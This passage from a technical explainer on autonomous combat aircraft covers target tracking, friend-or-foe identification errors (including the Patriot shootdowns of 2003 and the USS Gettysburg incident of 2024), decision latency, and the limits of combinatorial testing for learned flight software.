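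Suppose the software predicts that an aircraft is 20,000 m away, with a typical error of 100 m, and the radar measures 20,150 m, with a typical error of 50 m. Then K is 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 20,120 m. Its typical error is about 45 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. Repeated corrections like this work very well when the target moves as expected.

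Fighters manoeuvre unpredictably, so an engineer has to decide in advance how sharp a turn the filter should allow for. If the engineer assumes gentle flight, K stays small and the track lags behind a hard turn, while assuming violent flight keeps K large and makes the track jump with every measurement error. Many trackers run several models of motion side by side and give more weight to whichever fits best, but they still need a few measurements to detect that a turn has begun.

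### Combining sensors and aircraft

Fusion helps most when the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar measures distance well and an infrared sensor measures direction well, so together they fix a position better than either does alone. Two aircraft flying well apart can also locate a target without radar if each measures its direction by infrared, because the target is where the two lines cross. Even two similar sensors are better than one. If each has a typical error of 100 m, the average of their measurements has a typical error of about 71 m.

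That last figure assumes the errors are independent. If both aircraft take their own positions from the same faulty navigation signal, both may place the target 100 m too far east, and the average will be off by the same amount.

Errors can also spread through the network. One aircraft may send its track to another, which passes it on until it returns to the first aircraft, whose software counts it as new evidence. The calculated uncertainty then shrinks although nobody has measured the target again. Engineers can prevent some of this by tagging each report with its origin, or by using cautious formulas that allow for overlapping evidence but lose some of the accuracy gained from fusion.

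### Telling friend from enemy

An aircraft can locate a target to within a few metres and still misidentify it. Military aircraft carry a transponder that replies to coded radio signals from other aircraft or ground units, a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A correct reply is strong evidence that the target is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. Software therefore also uses other clues, such as the target's speed, flight path and radar transmissions.

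When few of the detected aircraft are hostile, a "hostile" label from even a good identification program is unreliable. Suppose 20 of 400 detected aircraft are hostile, and the program correctly labels 95% of the hostile aircraft and 95% of the others. It correctly labels 19 aircraft as hostile, but it also mislabels 19 of the other 380 as hostile, so half of its 38 "hostile" labels are wrong.

A second, independent check with the same accuracy would largely solve this problem. Both checks would call about 18 of the 20 hostile aircraft hostile, and only one of the other 380, so about 95% of the contacts that both called hostile would be hostile. If the two checks always made the same mistakes, perhaps because both relied on the same missing IFF reply, the figure would stay at one half.

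Engineers can also require stronger evidence before the software labels anything hostile. A stricter program might mislabel only 0.5% of harmless contacts but recognise only 80% of hostile ones. Of the same 400 contacts, it would correctly label 16 as hostile and wrongly label about two as hostile. Nearly nine in ten of its "hostile" labels would be right, but it would miss four enemies. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed combat identification in 1995 and concluded that forces could reduce friendly fire to a practical minimum but not prevent it entirely.

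### Jamming, decoys and stealth

An enemy can make each of these steps harder. The simplest form of jamming fills the radar's receiver with noise that hides real echoes. The jammer has an advantage at long range because its signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of distance, while the echo weakens with the fourth power. As the aircraft gets closer, the echo eventually becomes strong enough to detect. Until then, the radar may be able to measure the jammer's direction but not its distance.

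Other jammers send back altered copies of the radar's pulses, which make a target appear nearer, farther away or faster than it is. If the false echoes move smoothly, the Kalman filter will track them as it tracks real ones.

Decoys give the software more objects to track. When ten decoys accompany ten aircraft, it has twenty tracks instead of ten, and the number of possible pairings rises from about 3.6 million to 2.4 billion billion. Even with better matching, the software still has to work out which tracks are worth firing a missile at.

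Stealth makes an aircraft reflect less of the radar signal. Because of the fourth-power rule, an aircraft has to cut its reflection to a sixteenth to halve the distance at which a radar detects it, and to one ten-thousandth to cut that distance to a tenth. Near the limit of its detection range, the radar picks up the aircraft in some sweeps and misses it in others. The tracker then has to predict the aircraft's position during repeated gaps, when it may turn.

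These methods can also defeat several sensors at once. One jammer may affect every radar in a formation, and another may cut the data links that would have brought in outside help. In *Rage Against the Algorithm*, published in the month of the AlphaDogfight final, Afina (2020) argued that an enemy can attack the sensors and computers a program depends on, and that the winning program had faced no such attack.

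### The Patriot misidentifications of 2003

The best-documented failures of automated identification in combat come from Patriot, a ground-based US Army air defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, and a crew supervises missile launches. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired.

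The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. A jet beginning its descent fitted them. The inquiry thought that criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display.

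The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all the coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider view of the airspace. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

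US Central Command's investigation blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that a reply to the encrypted IFF query would have prevented the shot. By its account, the missing reply was so dangerous because the remaining criteria couldn't distinguish a descending jet from a missile. The radar tracked the Tornado accurately enough to hit it, so the failure was in identification.

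In April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) adds that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. The three stations belonged to the same kind of system and had crews with similar training, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources.

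The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the encrypted mode of identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The military also lacked the communication links and methods needed to match tracks from Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships, so a battery could be "very much alone".

Real targets were rare compared with friendly flights. According to the Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, during which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the engagements. The rate per sortie is rough because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. By the same rough count, the 95% identifier described earlier would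 have labelled about 2,000 friendly sorties hostile.

The crews could have held their fire, but their training discouraged it. Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings.

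Patriot is an imperfect guide to a CCA because it was an older system, and its crews were defending themselves against missiles that would have given them very little time. The lesson about human supervision applies best. The Air Force promises that a person will decide on every CCA weapon release, but this gives less protection if that person sees only the software's label and cannot check it another way.

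### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

Such mistakes still happen with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The aircrew ejected safely. The ship also fired at another F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy investigators' finding that the ship's IFF was not working and the people on watch did not know it. The data link had been dropping out, the radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. These systems should have made up for one another's failures, but they all had problems on the same night. The investigators still held the commanding officer responsible because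 the available information as a whole did not justify the shot. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships.

On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is still under way, so it is too early to blame a sensor, a procedure or a person. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

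People were in charge in all of these cases. An autonomous aircraft might misidentify targets less often than people do, but to show this, the Air Force would need error rates for both that it could compare.

### Better sensors and learned perception

The strongest public result on sensing is still the X-62A's 27 intercepts with the infrared pod. Infrared is especially useful against stealthy aircraft. Lockheed Martin integrated and ground-tested the pod in three months, according to D'Urso. The War Zone reports that the Air Force and General Atomics had already used the same pod on an MQ-20 to demonstrate autonomous detection and tracking.

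An aircraft can intercept another without knowing the distance to it. If the direction to the target stays constant while the gap closes, the two are on course to meet, so software can steer to keep that direction steady. But it needs the distance to decide when to fire a missile, because the missile has a limited range. The trial also barely tested the later steps of perception, because the target was a known T-38, so there was little matching to do and nothing to identify.

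Shared tracks have also worked in a live firing, when the MQ-28 hit its target in Australia using a crewed fighter's data. A group of CCA could also observe the same enemy from several angles. An enemy that leaves one aircraft's radar cone may still be inside another's, and a stealthy shape that returns little energy towards one radar may return more towards another. The benefit depends on the data links, so it shrinks as jamming gets heavier.

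Machine learning may get more out of each sensor. In August 2024, the Air Force asked industry for a radar for the X-62A that would let machine-learning software process its raw data, D'Urso reports. The software would also control the radar directly, using combinations of modes that a human operator could not manage. Conventional processing discards echoes below the detection threshold, but software working on raw data can add up faint echoes over several sweeps. It could also point the beam wherever the tracks are most uncertain. The radar flights had not begun by the August 2026 announcement, so these benefits are plausible but untested in flight.

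Learned identification has a data problem that is harder to fix. In Aerospace America, Caitlin Lee, Jesse Breau and Keeley Erhardt explain that a program could learn to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones using labelled examples. They warn that training combat software takes a lot of data and that simulators probably don't reflect the complexity of real combat. An air force can record its own jets at any time, but it has far fewer recordings of an enemy's newest fighters, and perhaps none of them using the jamming and tactics that the enemy is saving for a war.

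Afina gives a medical example of what happens when real data are worse than the training data. A Google Health program that screened eye scans for diabetic damage was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, but in real use it rejected more than a fifth of the scans because their quality was too low. Rejecting them was inconvenient but safer than guessing. Combat software can also label a contact "unknown" and keep watching, but only briefly when two jets are closing at several hundred metres a second.

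## How much time does it have to decide, and where does that time go?

Two fighters that meet nose to nose at close range have about a second before they pass each other. At long range, the software may have most of a minute to decide. A computer can choose a move in only a few thousandths of a second, and most of the delay comes from waiting for the sensors and for the aircraft to turn.

### Deadlines and worst cases

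A real-time system must finish every task before its deadline, and its average speed matters much less. Suppose an aircraft's controls need a new command every 20 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). One program always takes 15 ms to compute it. Another usually takes 5 ms but takes 200 ms once in a thousand cycles, for an average of about 5.2 ms. The first program is safer despite its slower average, because at 50 cycles a second the other misses a deadline roughly every 20 seconds, and the aircraft then flies on an old command for about a fifth of a second.

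The longest time a program could take is hard to determine on modern processors. A multi-core processor runs several programs at once on separate cores, which share memory and internal connections. Programs competing for these shared parts have to wait for one another and can take much longer than they would alone, according to *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator. Energy-saving features that change a core's speed can also alter the timing. The FAA prefers measurements on the actual chip with all its final software running, because simulations are less likely to reveal errors. The guidance covers civil aircraft, but a military jet with the same kind of chip has the same problem.

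Splitting the work over more cores tends to lower the average time but widen the gap between the best and worst cases, according to Thomas (2025) in *Designing for Safety and Reliability in Multicore Hard-Real Time Applications*. One remedy, from Sha, Caccamo and colleagues in *Real-Time Computing on Multicore Processors*, is to limit how much the cores can interfere with one another, so that engineers can analyse each core as if it were a separate chip.

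Processing time also depends on the number of aircraft in the fight. A trained network of fixed size does the same number of calculations for every decision, but a tracker does more as the number of contacts grows. With the standard method, the work of matching measurements to tracks grows roughly with the cube of their number, so adding ten decoys to ten aircraft multiplies it by about eight. The software is slowest in the most crowded fights, so engineers have to set the deadlines with those in mind.

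### From the opponent's turn to the aircraft's response

When an opponent begins a hard turn, the radar may be pointed elsewhere. If it spends 20 ms on each of 100 directions, it returns to the opponent only every two seconds, so the turn goes undetected for one second on average and two at worst. A radar that steers its beam electronically can return to an important target sooner, but it then scans other directions less often.

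The radar also has to look for long enough, a period called the dwell. To tell apart two speeds that differ by Δv, it needs to collect echoes for about

T = λ / (2Δv),

where λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 cm and a speed difference of 1 metre per second, that is 15 ms. A faster computer can't shorten the dwell, because the echoes have to arrive first.

Air forces publish little about the later delays in fighters, so the best measurements come from small drones. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, fitted a four-rotor drone with a car-type radar and made it dodge balls. A cheap single-board computer processed each radar frame in 13.65 ms, and the software then tracked the ball for a further median of 61 ms before reacting. About 75 ms passed between the first detection and the command to dodge. The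 drone then needed another 0.33 seconds to get out of the way, so moving took about four-fifths of the time after detection. It dodged the ball in all 39 outdoor manoeuvres.

They also calculated how fast a drone can safely fly towards a fixed obstacle:

v = R / (t + 2√(s/a)).

R is the distance at which the drone detects the obstacle, t is the delay before it reacts, s is the sideways distance it has to move, and a is its sideways acceleration. With R = 2 m, s = 0.8 m and a = 10 m/s², cutting the delay from 26 ms (an ordinary camera) to 7 ms (a very fast one) raises the safe speed from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s, or about 3%. Doubling the detection distance doubles the safe speed. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends this kind of calculation to include the time a drone takes to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

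A jet has a similar problem, since it has to roll before it can turn. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the engineers who tested the X-62A's safety monitor describe the jet's response with the equation

dN/dt = (u − N) / τ,

where u is the commanded g-load, N the actual one and τ a time constant. After τ seconds the jet has made 63% of the commanded change, and after 3τ about 95%. In flight, the measured load lagged slightly behind the command and overshot the set limit by a fraction of a g.

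A CCA also has to wait for a person to approve a missile shot. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) gives human visual reaction time as 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. Thinking about what was seen takes longer.

### A second at close range

The speed of 1,200 mph that Edwards Air Force Base gives for the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes is probably the jets' closing speed, with each flying at about 600 mph. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) treats it as the speed of each jet, but fighters seldom dogfight far above the speed of sound.

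At that closing speed, 536 metres per second, the jets cover 2,000 feet, the nearest they came to each other, in about 1.1 seconds. If the software's data are 0.1 seconds old, the opponent is 54 m closer than the data indicate. If each measurement has a time stamp, the software can easily correct most of that error by projecting the opponent's track forward 0.1 seconds. The projection will be wrong only if the opponent has changed course since the measurement. A new 6 g turn displaces the opponent by 0.3 m in a tenth of a second, but by 29 m in a full second.

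Prediction can't give back the time lost for manoeuvring, however. Starting at 2,000 feet, a jet that begins a 6 g turn at once can move about 38 m off its path before the two meet. With a delay of 0.1 seconds it can move 32 m, and with half a second only 12 m. (Real jets would do worse, because they need time to build up to 6 g.)

At long range, a tenth of a second hardly matters. Fighters closing at 1,500 mph from 20 miles apart take 48 seconds to meet, though the journalist Christopher Jay wrote that their decisions had to be "the next thing to instantaneous". A missile would arrive sooner, perhaps in 20 to 30 seconds, which still leaves time for a calculation that takes a second or two.

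### How delay causes oscillation

Delay can also make an aircraft unstable. Suppose its nose points too high and the software pushes it down. If the measurements are late, the software keeps pushing after the nose has reached the right angle, then sees that it has gone too far and pulls back, again too late. In a simple model, the software corrects an error x at a rate proportional to what the error was T seconds ago:

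dx/dt = −k x(t − T).

The error dies away only if kT is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, each swing is larger than the last. With k = 5 per second, the aircraft can tolerate a delay of up to 0.31 seconds. Halving k doubles the tolerable delay, but the aircraft then corrects its errors half as quickly.

Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, ran into this problem with a learned controller on a small fixed-wing drone. The drone flew smoothly in the simulator, but in real flight it pitched up and down so badly that the team had to halve the controller's outputs to keep it flying. They had trained the controller with an estimated delay of 10 ms between a command and its effect. Increasing the delay in the simulator produced similar oscillations. Training a new controller with a 100 ms delay removed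 them almost entirely, even though the team thought the real delay was much shorter.

Delay also hurt learned controllers in *FlightBench* (2024), a comparison of navigation software for drones. Communication between programs added about 45 ms. Training with random delays of 25 to 50 ms improved success and progress along the course by more than 50% for two of the methods. Engineers can prepare software for delay this way if they know roughly how long the delay will be.

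### Acting early or waiting for better data

Some delay is deliberate. If a sensor detects a target in 70% of its looks, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one detection is 91% after two looks and 97% after three. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), a study of vision software for tiny robots, gives the total delay as

τ = Nτₚ + τₐ,

where N is the number of looks, τₚ the time each one takes and τₐ the time the robot needs to accelerate. Two extra looks at 10 ms each cost about 11 m at a closing speed of 536 metres per second. If the looks are two seconds apart, as in the radar example, they cost more than 2 km.

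Waiting also improves speed estimates. Two position measurements with typical errors of 50 metres, taken one second apart, give a speed that is typically wrong by about 71 metres per second. If they are taken five seconds apart, the error falls to about 14 metres per second, as long as the target flies straight.

How long to wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, M the harm from shooting at a friendly aircraft and W the harm from giving a real enemy more time. Shooting now makes sense if pW is greater than (1 − p)M, that is, if

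p > M / (M + W).

If a mistaken shot is nine times as harmful as waiting, the software should fire only when the target is at least 90% likely to be hostile. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 thought they were about to be hit, so the harm from waiting seemed enormous, although a longer wait would probably have corrected the computer's label for the aircraft. Turning towards a doubtful contact is much easier to undo than firing at it, so the software can turn the aircraft early and postpone the shot.

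### The 2026 interceptor study

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) shows how these delays affect a small winged interceptor in real flight. The aircraft weighs about 2.9 kg and carries a single camera in its nose. Software finds the target in the image, a Kalman filter estimates its position, and a network trained by reinforcement learning sets the throttle and control surfaces directly. The training simulator included a delay of up to 60 ms between capturing an image and detecting the target. It also gave the control surfaces a time constant of 50 ms and the propeller one of 400 ms, so the propeller needed about 1.2 seconds to complete 95% of a change.

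The network had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flight tests the onboard programs supplied only 10 to 20 updates a second. At 10 updates a second, the aircraft could fly for 100 ms without new data. At 30 metres per second it covers 3 m in that time, and it had to get within 3 m of its target for an interception to count. The team call matching the two rates a key insight but don't report how many of the early failures the mismatch caused.

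The target was also hard to keep in view, and when an attempt failed, the team couldn't tell whether the network had flown badly or the camera software had lost the target. They solved this much as the X-62A team had, by supplying the target's position. A script calculated where an imaginary drone would appear in the camera image and passed that position to the Kalman filter.

The interceptor hit a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and a moving one in four of eight. In two of the four failures against the moving target, it missed by 5.6 and 7.3 m. In the other two, it steered away from the target, probably because the filter had produced an unreasonable position estimate despite perfect detections.

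Against a real drone whose pilot tried to evade, the team counted three successes in six attempts. The pilots took over each time to avoid a collision, so nobody knows whether the interceptor would have hit. Video images taken near the closest approach suggest distances of about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m, and the interceptor probably came closer after the last two were taken. In one of the failures, it chased a bird or another aircraft. Six attempts are too few to establish a reliable success rate.

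The waits for a detection were far longer than the computing delay. In one of the successful runs, the camera software lost the real target for at least 1.7 seconds, nearly 30 times the longest detection delay in the simulator. The filter bridged the gap by assuming that the target would keep moving much as before. That assumption would be much less reliable for a fighter in a hard turn.

Distance was especially hard to estimate, because a single camera has to infer it from the target's apparent size. Van Hamersveld and colleagues assumed that a single measurement of a target 100 m away would typically be wrong by about 21 m in distance but only 0.7 m sideways. The interceptor could therefore steer towards the target long before it had a good estimate of its distance.

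### Why the computer has to be on board

An aircraft can carry only so much computing equipment. Limited payload forced Mohta, Sun and colleagues to use efficient algorithms throughout their drone (*Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight*, 2018). A CCA can lift far more, but a heavier computer still leaves less capacity for fuel, sensors and missiles. Even the F-35 has needed a more powerful central computer, and its pilots have had to restart some systems in flight.

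Nearly all the power a computer uses turns into heat. Thin air at high altitude carries heat away poorly, and at 250 metres per second the air cools even less well because it warms by about 31 °C as the aircraft brings it to a stop. Many processors slow down when they get hot, so a program that met its deadlines on a laboratory bench might miss them in a long fight. Efficient software reduces the heat by using less power. *EdgeFlowNet* can estimate motion across a camera image 100 times a second on about one watt, although a fighter's radar and other sensors produce much more data.

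A large computer on the ground would avoid the weight and heat, and distance alone wouldn't rule it out, since a radio signal travels 300 km in a millisecond. But a link through a geostationary satellite takes at least 0.24 seconds each way, or about half a second to send the data and get a command back. Tactical data links such as Link 16 also have far too little capacity for uncompressed colour video, which would need about 1.1 billion bits a second from a camera like the interceptor's at 50 frames a second.

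The software that keeps the aircraft flying and gets it away from a missile has to run on board, and jamming is the decisive reason. A real-time system needs a reply before every deadline, and when an enemy blocks the link, the reply may never come. A person or another aircraft can still send orders and extra data while the link works.

### ALPHA's milliseconds

In 2016 a program called ALPHA showed that choosing a move can require little hardware. Psibernetix, a small US company, developed it with the University of Cincinnati and the Air Force Research Laboratory for simulated combat beyond visual range. ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, which treats statements such as "the enemy is far away" as partly true and feeds them into if-then rules. A learning program tuned the rules over many simulated fights.

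In the published example, ALPHA flew four fighters against two, with the sides starting about 100 km apart. Its aircraft had shorter-range missiles and no radar aircraft to help them. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped develop its tactics, flew against it repeatedly and lost every time without shooting down any of its aircraft. ALPHA's two-to-one advantage in numbers must have helped, but Lee could easily beat the program that previously controlled the same side.

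ALPHA ran on one core of an ordinary 3.2 GHz processor and completed a cycle for all four aircraft in 6.5 ms. Much of that time went on receiving and interpreting data. When Ernest and Cohen timed only the decision calculations that followed, ALPHA ran more than 1,100 times a second, so the decisions took less than a millisecond, or about a seventh of the full cycle.

Even the full cycle left out most of the work of building a usable picture from sensor data. ALPHA's data were noisy and could contain sensor failures, which made its task more realistic than that of the AlphaDogfight programs, but the simulator fused the data before ALPHA received them. The result therefore doesn't contradict Trimble, who called for great onboard computing power to turn imperfect sensor data into such a picture.

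Some descriptions of ALPHA exaggerate its advantage. Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen* repeats a university magazine's claim that it could plan more than 250 times faster than its opponents could blink. A blink lasts roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so the claim holds only if data handling is left out of the timing. Over the full cycle, ALPHA was about 15 to 60 times faster than a blink. Ernest and Cohen themselves write that pilots must react in microseconds, but two jets closing at 1,500 mph get less than a millimetre nearer in one microsecond.

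Beyond a certain point, faster decisions bring little benefit. If a radar updates a track once a second, ALPHA makes about 154 decisions from each measurement. The extra cycles may help it adjust its own flight or respond to a missile warning from another sensor, but they add no information about the enemy's position.

### What newer hardware can speed up

Newer processors shorten the time needed to interpret images and radar data, run trained networks and pass data between programs. *HEPP* (2025), a drone system that combines perception and planning, had an algorithm delay of about 7 ms in simulation. In a dense simulated forest it reached nearly 14 metres per second, at which speed it flew about 10 cm during that delay. It failed in 3 of 20 runs, but the delay was probably too short to be the cause.

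Better sensors can save more time than better processors. An electronically steered radar, like the one the Air Force is fitting to the X-62A, can recheck a target without waiting for a full sweep, and a longer detection range leaves more time for every later step. Engineers may also use the saved time for heavier processing that picks out fainter targets, so that the aircraft detects more targets without responding any faster.

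No processor can shorten the radar's dwell or make a heavy jet roll much faster. When an opponent has only just begun to turn, its motion doesn't yet show where it will go. The person who approves a shot has to look at the track and decide whether to believe it, which will often take longer than all the computing.

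## Why can testers not try every situation?

Each factor that can vary in an air battle multiplies the number of possible situations. Five starting distances and five kinds of weather make 25 combinations, and a third factor with five settings makes 125. Twenty such factors make about 95 trillion, before either side has made a move. Nobody can fly that many tests, and once both sides start choosing their moves, nobody can simulate every situation either. This doesn't mean that testers need to try them all, and for much ordinary software they don't.

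### Counting the engagements

Here is one way to arrive at twenty factors:

| What varies | Factors |
|---|---|
| Forces | number of friendly aircraft, number of enemy aircraft, enemy aircraft type, enemy missile type, friendly missiles left |
| Geometry | starting distance, direction to the enemy, the enemy's heading, own height, difference in height |
| Surroundings | cloud, wind, position of the sun, land or sea below |
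| Equipment | radar faults, infrared sensor faults, data-link delays |
| Enemy interference | jamming, decoys |
| Orders | rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire |

The list could be longer, since the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) names ten factors for the weather alone.

The twenty factors, with five settings each, give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, starting conditions. A computer that simulated a million engagements a second would need three years to run them all once.

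Suppose the fight then lasts ten rounds, and in each round both sides pick one of five actions, such as turning left or firing. Each round has 25 possible pairs of actions, so ten rounds multiply the total by 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. That makes about 9 × 10²⁷ engagements. The same computer would need nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ years to test them all, about 20,000 times the age of the universe.

A million engagements a second is a generous assumption. ALPHA, the simulated-combat program from 2016, took 6.5 ms per cycle on one processor core. At that speed, a ten-round engagement takes 65 ms, so running a million engagements a second would require 65,000 cores for ALPHA's side of the fight alone.

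The count is too high in one respect. Testers examine a particular program, and if it always responds the same way to the same data, the situation determines its choices. Only the opponent's choices then vary freely, which leaves 5³⁰ engagements, or about 9 × 10²⁰. Testing them all would take about 30 million years.

In another respect the count is far too low, because most of these factors vary continuously. With five settings, the directions to the enemy are 72 degrees apart. Ten settings per factor would multiply the number of starting conditions by 2²⁰, about a million, and the directions would still be 36 degrees apart.

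The Department of Defense puts the possible conditions and scenarios at "billions to trillions of combinations". At a million simulations a second, testing a trillion combinations would take less than 12 days, so their number alone wouldn't prevent testers from trying them all in a simulator. But there are far too many to try in the air. The X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026, and at that rate a billion intercepts would take about 300 million flights.

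### Why testers don't need every case

Engineers don't test crewed fighters in every situation either. They fly a limited number of combinations of speed and altitude and use aerodynamics to predict how the aircraft will behave in between. This works because an aircraft usually behaves similarly in similar situations. If it turns correctly towards a target 60 km away, it will almost certainly do so at 61 km.

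A crewed fighter also has a pilot who can adjust to situations the tests left out. The Department of Defense points out that an autonomous system has to make those adjustments itself, so testers have to check them too. The department adds that there may be no physical model for predicting what a learned component will do between test points.

Software testers have their own reason to expect that a small sample will be enough. Rick Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that one or two factors caused most of the software failures they studied. Progressively fewer failures needed three or more factors, and the group has never seen one that needed more than six. They call this pattern the interaction rule. In one of their examples, a fault appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Testing every pair of settings will find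 that fault without testing every combination of all the settings.

If the rule holds, testers need only a set of tests in which every possible combination of settings for any six factors turns up at least once. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. The simplest kind covers only pairs, so it can miss failures that need three or more conditions. Three factors with two settings each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

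| Test | Jamming | Sky | Data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | clear | working |
| 2 | off | cloudy | down |
| 3 | on | clear | down |
| 4 | on | cloudy | working |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But no test combines jamming, cloud and a broken data link, which is probably the hardest combination for the aircraft.

### How many tests the example needs

The number of groups of t settings, for n factors with v settings each, is

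vᵗ × n! / (t!(n − t)!).

The twenty factors in the example form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations in total. Each test covers 190 of them, one for every pair of factors, so testers need at least 25 tests to cover them all.

Twenty-five tests are too few for twenty factors. With 25 tests, each pair of settings would have to appear exactly once. For each factor, any given test has the same setting as four of the other 24. None of those 24 can match it on two factors, because that would repeat a pair. Each factor therefore uses up four different tests, so 25 tests can cover at most six factors. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes the standard construction that reaches this limit.

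For more factors, *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives a design with 45 tests that covers all pairs of settings for up to 35 factors with five settings each. Forty-five tests are therefore enough for twenty factors, and the minimum is between 26 and 45. Later searches may have found a smaller design. Colbourn maintained the standard tables of the best known sizes until 2025, but Grömping notes that mathematicians know the exact minimum only in special cases.

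At the X-62A's rate, 45 engagements would take about 14 flights, if the testers could produce the right cloud, jamming and sensor faults each time. That is far fewer than 95 trillion starting conditions, but it guarantees only that every pair of conditions is tested together. NIST teaching material on autonomy describes self-driving cars whose sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians when rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun combined. Pairwise tests might never have included all three conditions at once.

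Larger groups need many more tests:

| Settings per group | Groups to cover | Fewest possible tests | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 26 | 45 |
| 4 | about 3 million | 625 | about 9,300 |
| 6 | about 606 million | 15,625 | about 316,000 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from an argument about random tests. A random test includes a given group of t settings with probability 1/vᵗ. If there are M such groups, vᵗ × ln M random tests miss fewer than one of them on average, so some set of that many tests must include every group.

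A simulator that ran a million engagements a second would finish 316,000 tests in about a third of a second. Running even 15,625 tests in the air would take more than 4,600 flights at the X-62A's rate of tests per flight.

NIST calls tests that cover groups of four to six settings "effectively exhaustive", within reason, because in several studies such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But researchers can make that comparison only with programs small enough to test exhaustively, and mission software is far larger.

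Covering arrays are also useful for judging existing tests. NIST (2024) recommends working out which combinations a set of tests contains and checking the missing ones for problems. Suppose a flight programme tries every combination of five factors and keeps the other fifteen fixed. It covers 730 of the 4,750 pairs of values, or 15%. Repeating those flights adds flight hours but doesn't cover any more pairs, so total flight hours don't show how much has been tested.

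### Why learned software may break the rule

Programmers tend to write rules that refer to one or two conditions, such as a missile's distance, which probably helps explain the interaction rule. A neural network instead adds up weighted inputs in each layer, so its decision can depend a little on all twenty factors at once.

Suppose each factor is scored from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard), and the software fails whenever the total is above 60 out of 80. About one starting condition in 2,200 would cause a failure, or more than 40 billion conditions in all, but no group of six settings would be enough to cause one. A set of 45 tests that behaved like a random sample would have only about a 2% chance of including a failure, while a random set of 316,000 would include about 140. Mass simulation would therefore find this fault even though the interaction rule doesn't describe it.

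In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues consider many conventional methods for high-trust software poorly suited to autonomy. They write that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence". This claim is more modest than "effectively exhaustive", and it better describes what testers can expect from combinatorial testing of autonomous air-combat aircraft.

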